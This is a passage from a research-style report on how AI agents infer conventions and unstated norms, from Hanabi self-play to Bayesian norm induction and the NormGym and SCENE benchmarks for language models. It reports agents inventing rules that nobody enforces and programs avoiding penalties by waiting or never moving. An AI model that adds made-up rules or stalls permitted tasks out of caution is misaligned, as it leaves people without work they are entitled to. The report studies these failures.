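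Off-belief learning also depends on players taking turns. If both act at once and only once, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in an artificial order. This would not help the scheduling agents, because an agent that assumes its partner chose at random has no reason to prefer ten minutes to thirty.

### Which conventions people and agents use

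A drop in score between self-play and cross-play shows that agents relied on a convention, but not which one. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) describes a way to locate individual conventions in Hanabi. Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If players fail less often than the program predicts, they have probably used something beyond that literal content. The *convention gap* is the difference between the predicted and actual failure rates, in percentage points.

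A colour hint, for example, doesn't reveal a card's number, so playing the card immediately looks reckless. Off-belief agents at level 5 made 40.4 per cent of their plays this way. Judged by the literal content alone, 41.1 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8 per cent did. This one situation contributed three quarters of the agents' total gap. The agents had apparently learned that a colour hint marks a card as playable. (A partner who simply tends to hint playable cards would also produce a gap, so the measure can't prove that a convention exists.)

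Over all plays, the gap was 1.6 points for level-1 agents, 21.7 for level-5 agents and 26.2 for people, based on 425 games from a public website. People had a larger gap than level-5 agents but averaged fewer points per game (18.52 against 24.16), so the gap doesn't measure skill. People also relied on conventions earlier in the game than the agents did.

The biggest difference was in plays where a hint about one card tells the partner to play another, which Hanabi players call a *finesse*. In 193 cases, people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69.6 per cent of these plays would have been expected to fail, but only 5.7 per cent did. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays and gained little from them. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce a finesse, because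 it starts from a player whose hints describe only the cards they touch. The people sampled belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may never use the finesse either.

Fukushima and Puphal also blocked some of the agents' conventions. When level-5 agents could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, their average score fell by only 2 points, partly because they played many of those cards a turn later. When eight common situations were blocked one at a time, the drops in score added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. Agents can therefore lose a convention they use constantly and drop few points, as long as another convention can replace it.

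### Learning the partner's convention from a few observations

A stranger could study the rules of Hanabi for years without working out that this community uses the finesse. An agent that is to play with these people has to learn their conventions from them. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, proposed a method for agents that have a simulator of the task and a small sample of what the group's members did in particular situations. The agent trains in self-play, but its objective has a second part:

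(reward in the game) + λ × (sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over the observed pairs of situation *s* and action *a*)

The second part rises as the agent becomes more likely to do what the members did, and λ sets its weight.

The sample can be small because the method assumes the members already follow some equilibrium. Suppose the log of the shared pool shows A once took a machine at minute twelve. An agent that only imitates learns what to do at minute twelve, but one that also knows the members all follow the same rule, either ten minutes or thirty, can infer from that entry which rule it is.

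Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in a simulated traffic game with ten agents. Separate self-play runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Given a few observations of each member of a group, the augmented agents learned which side the group drove on and scored almost as well as agents that had trained with it, while agents that only imitated the observations did not. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) explains the benefit using the idea of a "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play ends in a given convention. Adding observations enlarges the basin of the partner's convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved this for a simplified form of learning, in games where following a convention earns a higher reward the more consistently others follow it.

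Observations help only if they come from situations where the possible conventions call for different actions. The equilibrium assumption can also mislead the agent. If the members follow a thirty-minute rule but A broke it at minute twelve, the agent would conclude that the rule was ten minutes. A small sample may also miss a rare convention. Fukushima and Puphal report that even with many games to learn from, programs trained to imitate human Hanabi players picked up the common conventions but not the finesse, a rarer one. An agent that joins a whole community must also work out which actions its members penalise.

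Observationally augmented self-play requires new training for each new group. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) wanted agents to reuse what they had learned about the task. They divided the agent's network into a task module, which the agent uses with every partner, and a separate module for each partner. The agent multiplies the probabilities that the two modules give to each action, then rescales the products to add up to 1. During training, a penalty pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners.

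Suppose two players have four levers and earn a point if they both pull the same good one. In situation A only lever 1 is good, while in situation B levers 2 and 4 both are. Half the training partners pull lever 2 in situation B, and the other half pull lever 4. The task module then puts all its weight on lever 1 in A and divides it equally between levers 2 and 4 in B. With a new partner, the agent is right immediately in A and has an even chance in B, where it only has to learn which good lever this partner prefers. If the task later changes in A but not in B, the agent can keep using the same lever in B.

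This works only if the agent knows which partner it is playing with and new partners resemble the training partners. Shih and colleagues also assume that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about its choice in another, which is often false. A driver who keeps right on one street will keep right on the next, but an agent built on this assumption would have to learn the convention separately on each street.

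### Steering a partner towards a better convention

An agent that always adopts its partner's convention will also adopt a bad one. That makes sense if the partner can't change, but the partner may know a better convention and be willing to switch. In October 2026, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, in *ConventionPlay*, presented a method that trains agents to find out. It has three stages:

1. Many separate self-play runs produce a population of agents that each follow one fixed convention. A program tests all pairs in cross-play and groups together the agents that score similarly with the same partners. Each group counts as a convention.
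2. A second population learns to follow several of these conventions, but never all of them. Each of these agents trains only with partners from a random selection of the groups.
3. The final agent trains with both populations. It isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it has to try out a better convention and see whether the partner follows.

A trial like this is worthwhile only if the partner is likely enough to switch. Suppose the scheduling agents will share machines for 20 rounds. Each earns 2 per round under their current thirty-minute rule and would earn 3 under a ten-minute rule. If B tries ten minutes for four rounds while A keeps to thirty, neither earns anything in those rounds. In each of the other 16, they earn 3 each if A then switches, or 2 each if A doesn't and B goes back. If A switches with probability *q*, B expects to earn 16 × (2 + *q*) in total, compared with 40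 without the trial, so the trial is worthwhile if *q* is above one half. If B needed only two rounds to find out whether A would switch, the threshold would be about 22 per cent.

Sriraman and colleagues compared ConventionPlay with seven agents trained by earlier methods or variants of them. In one test game, players try to match each other's choice among eight actions over 20 rounds. In another, they try to meet at one of six landmarks, and in a third, called Task-Relay, they build an object together in one of five ways. The table shows scores for the versions in which every convention has a different value. The maximum score is 100, but many partners can't reach it because they don't know the best convention.

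| Game | Type of partner | ConventionPlay | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching actions | Adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Landmarks | Adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The other agents did badly with adaptive partners in Task-Relay because each side kept waiting for the other to commit to a way of building the object. In the matching game, when the partner always used the worst convention, ConventionPlay tried alternatives for three to six rounds before adopting it, while most of the others adopted it after one to three. Sriraman and colleagues report that this lowered performance by 0 to 5 per cent with fixed partners and raised it by 10 to 50 per cent with adaptive ones. The loss with fixed partners was larger in a version of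 Task-Relay where only some conventions were better than others. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 there, and the best of the other agents scored 81.3.

ConventionPlay has to find the conventions before it meets its partner, and the researchers set how many it looks for. The most they set was eight, and real tasks may have far more, some of them overlapping. All the test partners were programs, and the method assumes that a partner either sticks to one convention or follows the other player's lead. If both companies installed ConventionPlay, each agent would meet a partner that was also trying to lead, and it did not train with partners of that type.

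### Cues that both partners can see

The 0.9 lever helps strangers because both can see that it is different. Something similar may help people who must quickly decide who goes first. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (July 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues recorded 3,456 interactions among 96 people in a simple computer game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths crossed. Each player began with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. Crossing first earned another 50. If they collided, both lost all their points, and the vehicle's player was penalized a further 100 points and the pedestrian's player 150.

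Comparing good interactions with bad ones, Yang and colleagues identified three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** It becomes clear early who will cross first. The researchers measured this as the entropy of a forecast over three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first, collision). Entropy is 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely and about 0.57 when one has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each.
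- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority and the other yields. An angle for each player runs from 0° (concerned only with their own progress) to 90° (only with the other's). In good interactions the two angles soon add up to about 90°. A lower sum means that both are pushing ahead, and a higher one that both are holding back.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first. When neither has an advantage, the vehicle tends to.

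Yang and colleagues call these principles social norms, but in this report's terms they are closer to conventions, since nobody punishes a player for ignoring them.

The researchers then tested five small, fast language models on recorded human games. Given only a description of the task, three of the models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick) created a higher risk of collision than people did but were no more likely to cross first. When the prompt included the three principles, these models' collision risk fell below the human level, and they crossed first about as often as people did.

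Language models were too slow for live play, so Yang and colleagues trained small programs to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt and paired these programs with people. With the three principles, the two players' combined score was almost four times as high as with the plain prompt, and 43 per cent higher than in the earlier games between people. Much of this gain probably came from avoiding the heavy collision penalties. The score was only 12 per cent higher than with a prompt that simply put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first.

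Programs that learned by imitating the human players did worse than the one given the principles. The program trained only on the best human interactions did even worse than those trained on a mixture, presumably because it had never seen anyone recover from a bad start. Any method that learns a convention from successful examples may have the same problem.

Advantage awareness added little when a model faced recorded human players but a great deal when a program played against its own copy. Two identical programs need some difference between their situations to decide which one yields, and a better starting position provides one. Some situations offer no such cue. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses cases where several options still look the same after training has removed all arbitrary conventions. It proposes using what both agents are paying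 attention to as the cue.

The pedestrian game also differs from Hanabi and the lever game because each player would rather go first. Yang and colleagues found a cue that usually settles who does, but partners with different ideas of fairness might not accept it.

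## Inferring a community's rules from what its members do

Suppose a third company joins the pool of test machines and brings its own scheduling agent, C. Nobody gives C the handbook, but it can watch the other members. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method would let C learn habits from what it sees, but not a list of rules. A rule such as "never take a machine that has been idle for less than thirty minutes" is more useful than a habit because it also covers machines and situations that C hasn't seen. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes how an agent could infer such rules.

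### A game with norms added

They start with the Markov game, a standard model of agents that act repeatedly in a shared world. At each step, every agent chooses an action, the actions change the state of the world, and each agent receives a reward. A *norm-augmented Markov game* adds norms, a penalty for breaking them, and beliefs about them.

A norm here is a function ν that takes an agent's history (the states so far and what the agent did in them) and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it didn't. A prohibition names an action and a result that the action must not produce. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline, as in "once your job has finished, wipe the machine within twenty steps".

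Each agent starts by assigning a prior probability to every possible set of norms. This is its confidence, before it has seen anything, that agents will comply with the norms in the set at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a small rate of violation. A norm can therefore hold even if members occasionally break it.

Finally, each norm has a violation cost, which changes the agent's reward from *R* to

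*R*′ = *R* − Σ *P*(*N* | *h*) × (total cost of the norms in *N* that the agent breaks).

Here *h* is what the agent has observed, and the sum runs over all possible sets of norms *N*. An agent that is 40 per cent confident in a norm with a violation cost of 1 expects to lose 0.4 by breaking it.

Nobody punishes violators in this version, so agents can't learn from sanctions or from their absence. Instead, agents have a built-in reluctance to break norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that motivation is a smaller problem for machines than for people, because designers can often build in the motivation to comply. The machines still have to learn what the norms are.

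### One update by hand

C learns by comparing what members do with what they would do if a given norm existed. To make the comparison, it needs to know roughly what they want.

Take the thirty-minute rule as the candidate. C begins with 5 per cent confidence in it, the prior that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave every candidate norm. A has a job waiting and finds a machine that has been idle for twelve minutes. Taking it is worth 1 to A, and waiting for another is worth 0.9. If the rule exists, taking the machine also has a violation cost of 1, so it is worth 0. (The cost of 1 comes from the experiments, and the other values are invented.) In the model, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the action's value, so it usually takes the better action but not always. The probability that A waits is

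- with the rule, e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0) ≈ 0.711;
- without it, e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^1) ≈ 0.475.

A waits, so by Bayes' rule C multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.711 / 0.475, or about 1.50. The odds rise from 5 : 95 to about 7.5 : 95, a probability of 7.3 per cent. The table shows what happens if C repeatedly sees members wait.

| Times C has seen a member wait | C's confidence in the rule |
|---|---|
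| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 15 | 96% |

If a member then takes a machine at minute twelve, the odds are multiplied by 0.289 / 0.525, or 0.55, and C's confidence drops to 92 per cent.

An observer learns little from a member's restraint unless the member had something to gain by acting. If A had no use for the machine and taking it would have been worth −2, C's confidence would have risen only from 5 per cent to 5.2 per cent on seeing A leave it alone.

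### The assumption that everyone shares the norms

This calculation assumes that A knows whether the rule exists. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, each agent makes this kind of assumption about all the others, supposing that they share one set of norms and know it for certain. Otherwise, C would have to infer what A believes the rules are, which depends on what A has seen B do, and so on. The assumption lets C ignore everyone's beliefs and infer the norms directly. C can also pool its evidence, so that five observations of each of three members count as fifteen.

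The experiments used 68 candidate norms, which can form 2⁶⁸ different sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰. That is still too many to evaluate, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan have agents update their belief in each norm separately, as if it were the only one. This *mean-field approximation* replaces one enormous calculation with 68 small ones.

The shared-norms assumption leads to errors when members follow different rules. Suppose A follows a ten-minute rule and B a thirty-minute one. C multiplies the odds of the thirty-minute rule by 1.50 whenever B waits at minute twelve, and by 0.55 whenever A takes a machine at minute twelve. If C sees both equally often, its confidence in the thirty-minute rule falls towards zero. It will then take B's machines too early, although B has followed the thirty-minute rule every time.

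Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, studied a similar problem in simulated language learners that hear several speakers but have to settle on one grammar. A learner that assumes all the speakers share one grammar will be much too confident in the majority's version. If speakers make errors 5 per cent of the time and two out of three sentences fit one of two grammars, the learner will treat the evidence as favouring that grammar by 19 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Smith suggests using learners that allow for differences between individuals. Some existing methods sort agents into groups by their behaviour. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews ways of detecting norms, these methods are promising but have trouble with scale and with how finely to separate the norms of different groups.

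A mismatch does much less damage if members can talk, at least among people. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, taught each of 1,348 people one of three procedures for choosing spots in a virtual car park, then had them play 16 rounds in pairs. Partners chose at the same time and got a discount if they picked different spots of the same colour. Some pairs could chat for up to five minutes after the eighth round. The table shows how many pairs ended up using a procedure that at least one partner had learned.

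| | Could chat | Could not chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Both learned the same procedure** | 59% | 24% |
| **They learned different procedures** | 52% | 11% |

The difference between 59 and 52 per cent was not statistically significant. The 24 per cent figure shows that a shared procedure is often not enough by itself, perhaps because partners still had to work out who would play which part. Some pairs that had learned different procedures and couldn't talk still coordinated by inventing a simpler one. For example, one partner always took the cheaper spot, which was easy to follow but less fair than taking turns.

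### Acting on an uncertain rule

An agent that followed the reward formula exactly would have to weigh every possible set of norms before each action. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan try two simpler methods. With *thresholding*, the agent follows every norm whose probability is at least 95 per cent and ignores the others. With *sampling*, it draws a set of norms at random, weighted by its beliefs, follows that set for ten or fifteen steps, then draws again. If C is 75 per cent confident in the thirty-minute rule, it will ignore the rule under thresholding but follow it about three quarters of the time under sampling.

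Both methods can differ greatly from the formula. In the worked example, taking the machine early gains C 0.1 compared with waiting, and the expected loss from breaking the rule equals C's confidence in it. C should therefore comply as soon as its confidence passes 10 per cent, which takes two observations, but with thresholding it waits for fifteen. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that thresholding may suit cases where violations cause large losses, but that seems right only if the threshold is much lower. Sampling makes C try out norms it is unsure of, which can be useful when nobody in the group knows the norms yet.

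Obligations need an extra step, because an agent that only collects rewards won't plan for a future deadline. Once something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to a second planning mode and works towards the required goal while still respecting prohibitions. Further obligations join a queue.

### Watching three experienced agents

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested all this in a simulated world of apple orchards beside a river. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster where more of them are left, and more slowly when the river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

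Three experienced agents, one in each role, followed two prohibitions and three obligations. For example, they could not take apples from someone else's territory, cleaners had to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it was dirty, and farmers had to pay cleaners in apples. A fourth agent had 300 steps to pick out these five norms from the list of 68 candidates, using thresholding. In the table, recall is the share of the real norms that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of accepted norms that were real. The figures are averages over 13 runs.

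| Step | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had accepted roughly thirteen norms, including about four of the five real ones. Watching for longer raised recall and lowered precision. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision at the end was 0.06 and recall was 0.57. Judging from these averages, the learner seems to have accepted roughly nine to twelve false norms whether the group followed one real norm or five.

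Earlier methods that learn norms by trial and error, without planning or explicit rules, needed millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors this learner, because it started with a good model of the world and of the other agents, could see everything they did, and had a list of possible norms that included the correct ones. It cannot learn a norm that is missing from the list, however long it watches. *NormGym* (2026) and *Reading the Room* (2026) give language models a similar task.

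With the five norms, the agents together collected more reward than a group without norms, and far fewer fields dried out. Cleaning the river seems to have helped most. Bans on picking apples where few were left had little effect, probably because the agents gave up apples now in exchange for more later.

### Duties that look absent and bans that don't exist

The learner did worst at inferring the farmers' duty to pay cleaners. After 300 steps, its average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. A farmer had to chase down a cleaner to pay it, and often failed. The learner expected agents to fulfil their duties, so it often took these failures as a sign that there was no duty. But a long chase is quite good evidence of a duty, even if the farmer never reaches the cleaner. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner would distinguish failing to comply with a norm from having no norm.

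The learner sometimes made the opposite mistake and inferred a ban that didn't exist. Because the experienced agents kept cleaning the river, it rarely became very dirty, and the learner sometimes concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of it is dirty. Such a ban would give agents an extra reason to clean the river, which is probably why the experienced agents' cleaning seemed to support it. In the machine pool, C could similarly infer a ban on Sunday bookings if nobody booked a machine on Sundays only because nobody had work then.

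People also turn avoidance into prohibition, but they do so as they pass advice on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025), participants read that it was unsafe for imaginary creatures called Glerks to eat purple berries because the berries were poisonous. They wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and the next participants learned from these texts. Over four generations, the texts tended to lose the reason and keep only the instruction. Averaged over five stories of this kind, agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.5 to 4.3 on a six-point scale. Many participants still knew that the action was unsafe, but they increasingly thought that Glerks would be punished for it.

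Most of the learner's other false norms probably came from overlaps in the list. It contained seven versions of the cleaners' duty, with thresholds from 30 to 60 per cent dirt. A cleaner that always starts at 30 per cent complies with all seven, so its behaviour supports all of them.

The mean-field approximation makes this worse. Suppose C considers a twenty-minute rule as well as the thirty-minute one, and has seen members wait at minute twelve on fifteen occasions. When C updates the two rules separately, its confidence in each reaches 96 per cent, but one rule would be enough to explain what C saw. If breaking both rules at once carries no greater penalty than breaking one, an exact calculation gives each rule a probability of about 50 per cent, with only a 2.5 per cent chance that both exist. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, because evidence for one explanation reduces the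 need for another. A learner that treats every rule as the only one can't make this adjustment.

The low precision therefore somewhat overstates the harm. A cleaner that believes it must clean at 30 per cent and also at 40 per cent still behaves as it should. But an agent that refuses to move whenever the river is dirty, or to book machines on Sundays, loses something by obeying a rule that nobody else follows.

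### Passing norms on

In another experiment, six agents, two in each role, died at staggered times. When an agent died, a newcomer took over its role with only 5 per cent confidence in each norm. Three of the original agents knew the norms, and all six chose which norms to follow by sampling.

The ban on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations did not reliably persist even when agents lived for 600 steps, although a single learner had picked up most norms within 300. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this loss *collective forgetting*.

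Sampling was probably one reason the obligations didn't last. Cleaning the river could take up to 20 steps, but agents drew a new set of norms every ten. If a job spans three draws, an agent that is 90 per cent confident in the duty finishes it 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), and one that is 50 per cent confident finishes it 12.5 per cent of the time. To the others, an agent that gives up halfway looks like one with no duty, so their confidence falls and they give up more often too. Prohibitions don't have this problem, because agents comply with them one action at a time. The obligations might have lasted longer if agents had finished each duty before drawing again.

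The number of agents to learn from also mattered. A newcomer could learn the prohibition from all five others, but its role's duties only from the one other agent in that role. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) helps to show why this might matter. It models a chain in which each learner observes one predecessor, updates its beliefs and samples a language from them. In the long run, each language's frequency matches its prior probability, whatever the first generation spoke. A norm with a prior probability of 5 per cent would therefore be in force only 5 per cent of the time, and giving each learner more evidence would only delay the decline.

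Smith showed that learning from several teachers changes this result, because learners then tend to adopt the majority's version. His equations can be applied to a norm that everyone follows at first, with a prior of 5 per cent and an error rate of 5 per cent. Its share eventually falls to 5 per cent if each learner watches one teacher five times, but stays at about 97 per cent if each watches five teachers once. The comparison with the apple world is loose, since Smith's populations are infinite and his learners choose only once. Still, it suggests a rule that only a few members ever have occasion to follow is easily lost, even if they all know it well.

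### Groups that start without norms

Finally, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out the experienced agents. Three learners, one in each role, drew a new set of norms every 15 steps. With 5 per cent confidence in each of 68 candidate norms, an agent first draws an average of 3.4 norms by chance. The other two see it comply, assume that it knows the rules, and become slightly more confident in those norms and more likely to follow them. Groups in the naming game amplified small leads in a similar way, though those agents found out after every meeting whether they had matched.

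To check for agreement, the researchers compared the arithmetic and geometric means of the agents' confidence in a norm. If two agents are 98 per cent confident and the third is 5 per cent confident, the arithmetic mean is 67 per cent but the geometric mean is only 36 per cent. The geometric mean gets close to 100 per cent only if all three agents are confident. Both means rose, and the geometric mean eventually rose sharply. But the researchers plotted only the top five of the norms that ended above 95 per cent. Their result shows that agents can reach full agreement on some norms without being told any, but it doesn't show how often a norm that one agent tries out will catch on.

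Many of the norms that emerged were useless. A duty for egalitarians to clean the river appeared in about eight of the 13 runs, but so did a ban on moving when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. In about six runs, the agents came to believe they must not move while facing east. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare such norms to "silly rules", researchers' term for enforced rules whose content doesn't directly affect anyone's welfare.

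Nothing in the process favours useful norms. If the violation cost is high enough, agents will stick to any norm they all believe in, however many apples they lose by doing so. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses a different process in Markov games, where agents compare norms by expected reward and the more rewarding ones can spread. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan likewise expect better norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which ones they follow. An agent that kept checking whether a norm increased its reward would be less likely to follow a norm of standing still when facing east, but it might also stop cleaning the river when others would do it.

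## How well language models learn unstated rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had to pick norms from a list of 68, whereas a language model can state any candidate rule in words. But its training data describes many human customs, which makes it hard to test whether it has learned a rule from the group. A model that queues politely in a simulated shop may be relying on that data and ignoring what the other customers do. Two studies avoid this problem by using silly rules that are unlikely to be in any model's training data. They measure *normative competence*, the ability to learn a group's rules from its behaviour and sanctions and to act on them.

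### A newcomer in a simulated café

In *NormGym*, the model controls a newcomer that joins a group without knowing its rules. The group is in a café drawn as a grid, where the newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step it moves one cell or waits. The other five to nine agents are simple programs in orange, green or blue shirts, and all but one of them obey a hidden norm. An agent can always break the norm, but a red X then marks it for one step, and the others can see it. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation.

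The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step, the model receives a picture of the café, a text description and a record of its last ten steps, and it writes down its current guess at the norm. Its final guess then stays fixed for six tests, three in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. By design, the shortest route in every test breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

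The 50 norms fall into four families. The table shows the success rates in the café, in per cent.

| Family and example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access:** leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 36.1 | 100.0 |
| **Procedure:** never move on two turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
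| **Coordination:** queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 | 37.5 | 88.0 |
| **Allocation:** each shirt colour has its own door | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 | 15.2 | 67.0 |
| **All norms** | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 24.0 | 88.0 |

Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café, so finding its way around was not the difficulty. It also applied what it had learned to the other buildings, where it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of tests.

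A model can fail because it hasn't learned the norm or because it can't follow the norm it has learned. To separate the two, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct norm, and its success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. Not having learned the norm therefore accounted for about 47 points of the shortfall, and the model still failed about nine tests in a hundred when given the norm. The gap between the two success rates was widest for queues. The researchers ran this check only with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear how much of the other models' failure came from not having learned the norm.

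The human figures are not fully comparable with the models' because the researchers kept only the best human performance on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, from a random selection of 25, so each human figure is the best of about four people's results, while each model had one learning period per norm. The figures show that people can solve the tests, as the researchers intended, but an average participant may have done much worse.

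Four smaller open-weight models almost never succeeded. The researchers also trained two designs of conventional learning program from scratch, with a million steps of practice for each norm, and the better design succeeded in 12.7 per cent of tests. These programs reached nearly all their goals in the café when there were no penalties, but with penalties they waited on more than half of all steps and never moved in about a fifth of the tests. An agent can avoid breaking a rule it doesn't understand by doing nothing, so the tests count a newcomer as successful only if it also finishes its task.

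### Learning from one's own violations and from other agents

The stronger models' beliefs about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after another agent's violation, and barely at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

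In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed by step 40 that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 such moves, and none received a red X. Every violation in this café brings an immediate sanction, so one of those moves should have been enough to refute the belief. Even if the group had punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would have been 0.9¹⁷³, or about one in 80 million. The model revised this belief only at step 96, when one of its own moves brought a penalty.

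The prompts may explain part of this. Everyone's violations appeared as a red X in the picture, but according to the paper, the newcomer's own sanctions were also mentioned in the text and in the model's record of past steps. A fairer comparison would describe the newcomer's violations and other agents' violations in the same words.

If the asymmetry is real, an agent deployed outside a simulation would do some damage each time it joined a new group, because it would learn some rules only by breaking them. In the machine pool, agent C would have to ruin somebody's job to find out how long it should have waited.

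Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, found somewhat more learning from others. They placed models in simulated group chats. The other members, played by a language model, followed a hidden norm and reacted when the newcomer broke it. In one chat, members answered bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. After a reaction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, changed its tone or otherwise backed down 84.3 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 79.7 per cent of the time. Four open-weight models did so between 58 and 72 per cent of the time. Overall, the models responded less often to mocking imitation (61.4 per cent) than to an open rebuke (80.4 per cent).

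An apology doesn't show that the model has understood the rule, so Jacniacki and Bilski also counted how often the others had demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it. For Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more demonstrations went with fewer later breaches (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24), while the other four models showed no clear relationship. The two stronger models may well have learned something by watching. But a model that first breaks a norm late in a chat has also seen more demonstrations by then, and its norm may simply have been easier to follow.

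The chats also showed that models have habits that are hard to drop. Compliance averaged 99.3 per cent when the group used first names and other informal address, and 64.3 per cent when it expected formal address. A model that is informal by default can look as if it has adapted to an informal group.

### Rules that nobody enforces

The models' final beliefs in *NormGym* often contained rules that didn't exist. The researchers split each belief into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules that Opus 5 stated, 43 per cent were spurious and another 29 per cent only repeated instructions from the prompt, such as avoiding collisions. In one case Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but also invented a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas.

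Opus 5 had the highest success rate of all the models tested, so the extra rules do not necessarily prevent success. The same was true of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner. However, a newcomer that believes in a false rule may object when others do something harmless.

### Training on the skill

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a narrower task, helped only a little. The researchers took a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried four exercises:

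| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise before and after training | Success in the café with new norms |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted and efficient action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Both choosing and judging | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The untrained model never succeeded in the café. With three tests for each of the 17 norms, 13.7 per cent is seven successes out of 51, and 3.9 per cent is two. The model clearly improved at the exercises, even with norms it hadn't trained on, so the weak point was using these skills over a long interaction. The exercises supplied the evidence and the question, whereas in the café the newcomer has to decide what to watch and when to doubt its current belief. After training, the model's beliefs still barely changed when it saw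 other agents comply or receive sanctions. A larger model might benefit more, but the researchers didn't train one.

### A debate that shuts out newcomers

*Reading the Room* uses silence as a different sanction. Two agents running GPT-5 Nano discuss difficult multiple-choice exam questions. A newcomer running Gemma 3 4B, a small model, does better on these questions if it can read their reasoning. The two agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed a hidden rule, and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 rules include adding a check mark, starting with a greeting and replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal".

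Each run has 50 questions. At first the newcomer mostly observes how the two members write to each other, then it takes part more and more often. In the simplest version, its only help is a record of its last ten debates. Newcomers in this version rarely followed the rule, even when a version of Claude Sonnet replaced the small model.

But this *memory-only* newcomer had to discover that a rule existed as well as work out what it was, because its instructions didn't mention one. The instructions were to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others avoided discussion. A model could reasonably respond to silence by being friendlier or explaining its answer better, without inferring that it had left out a check mark.

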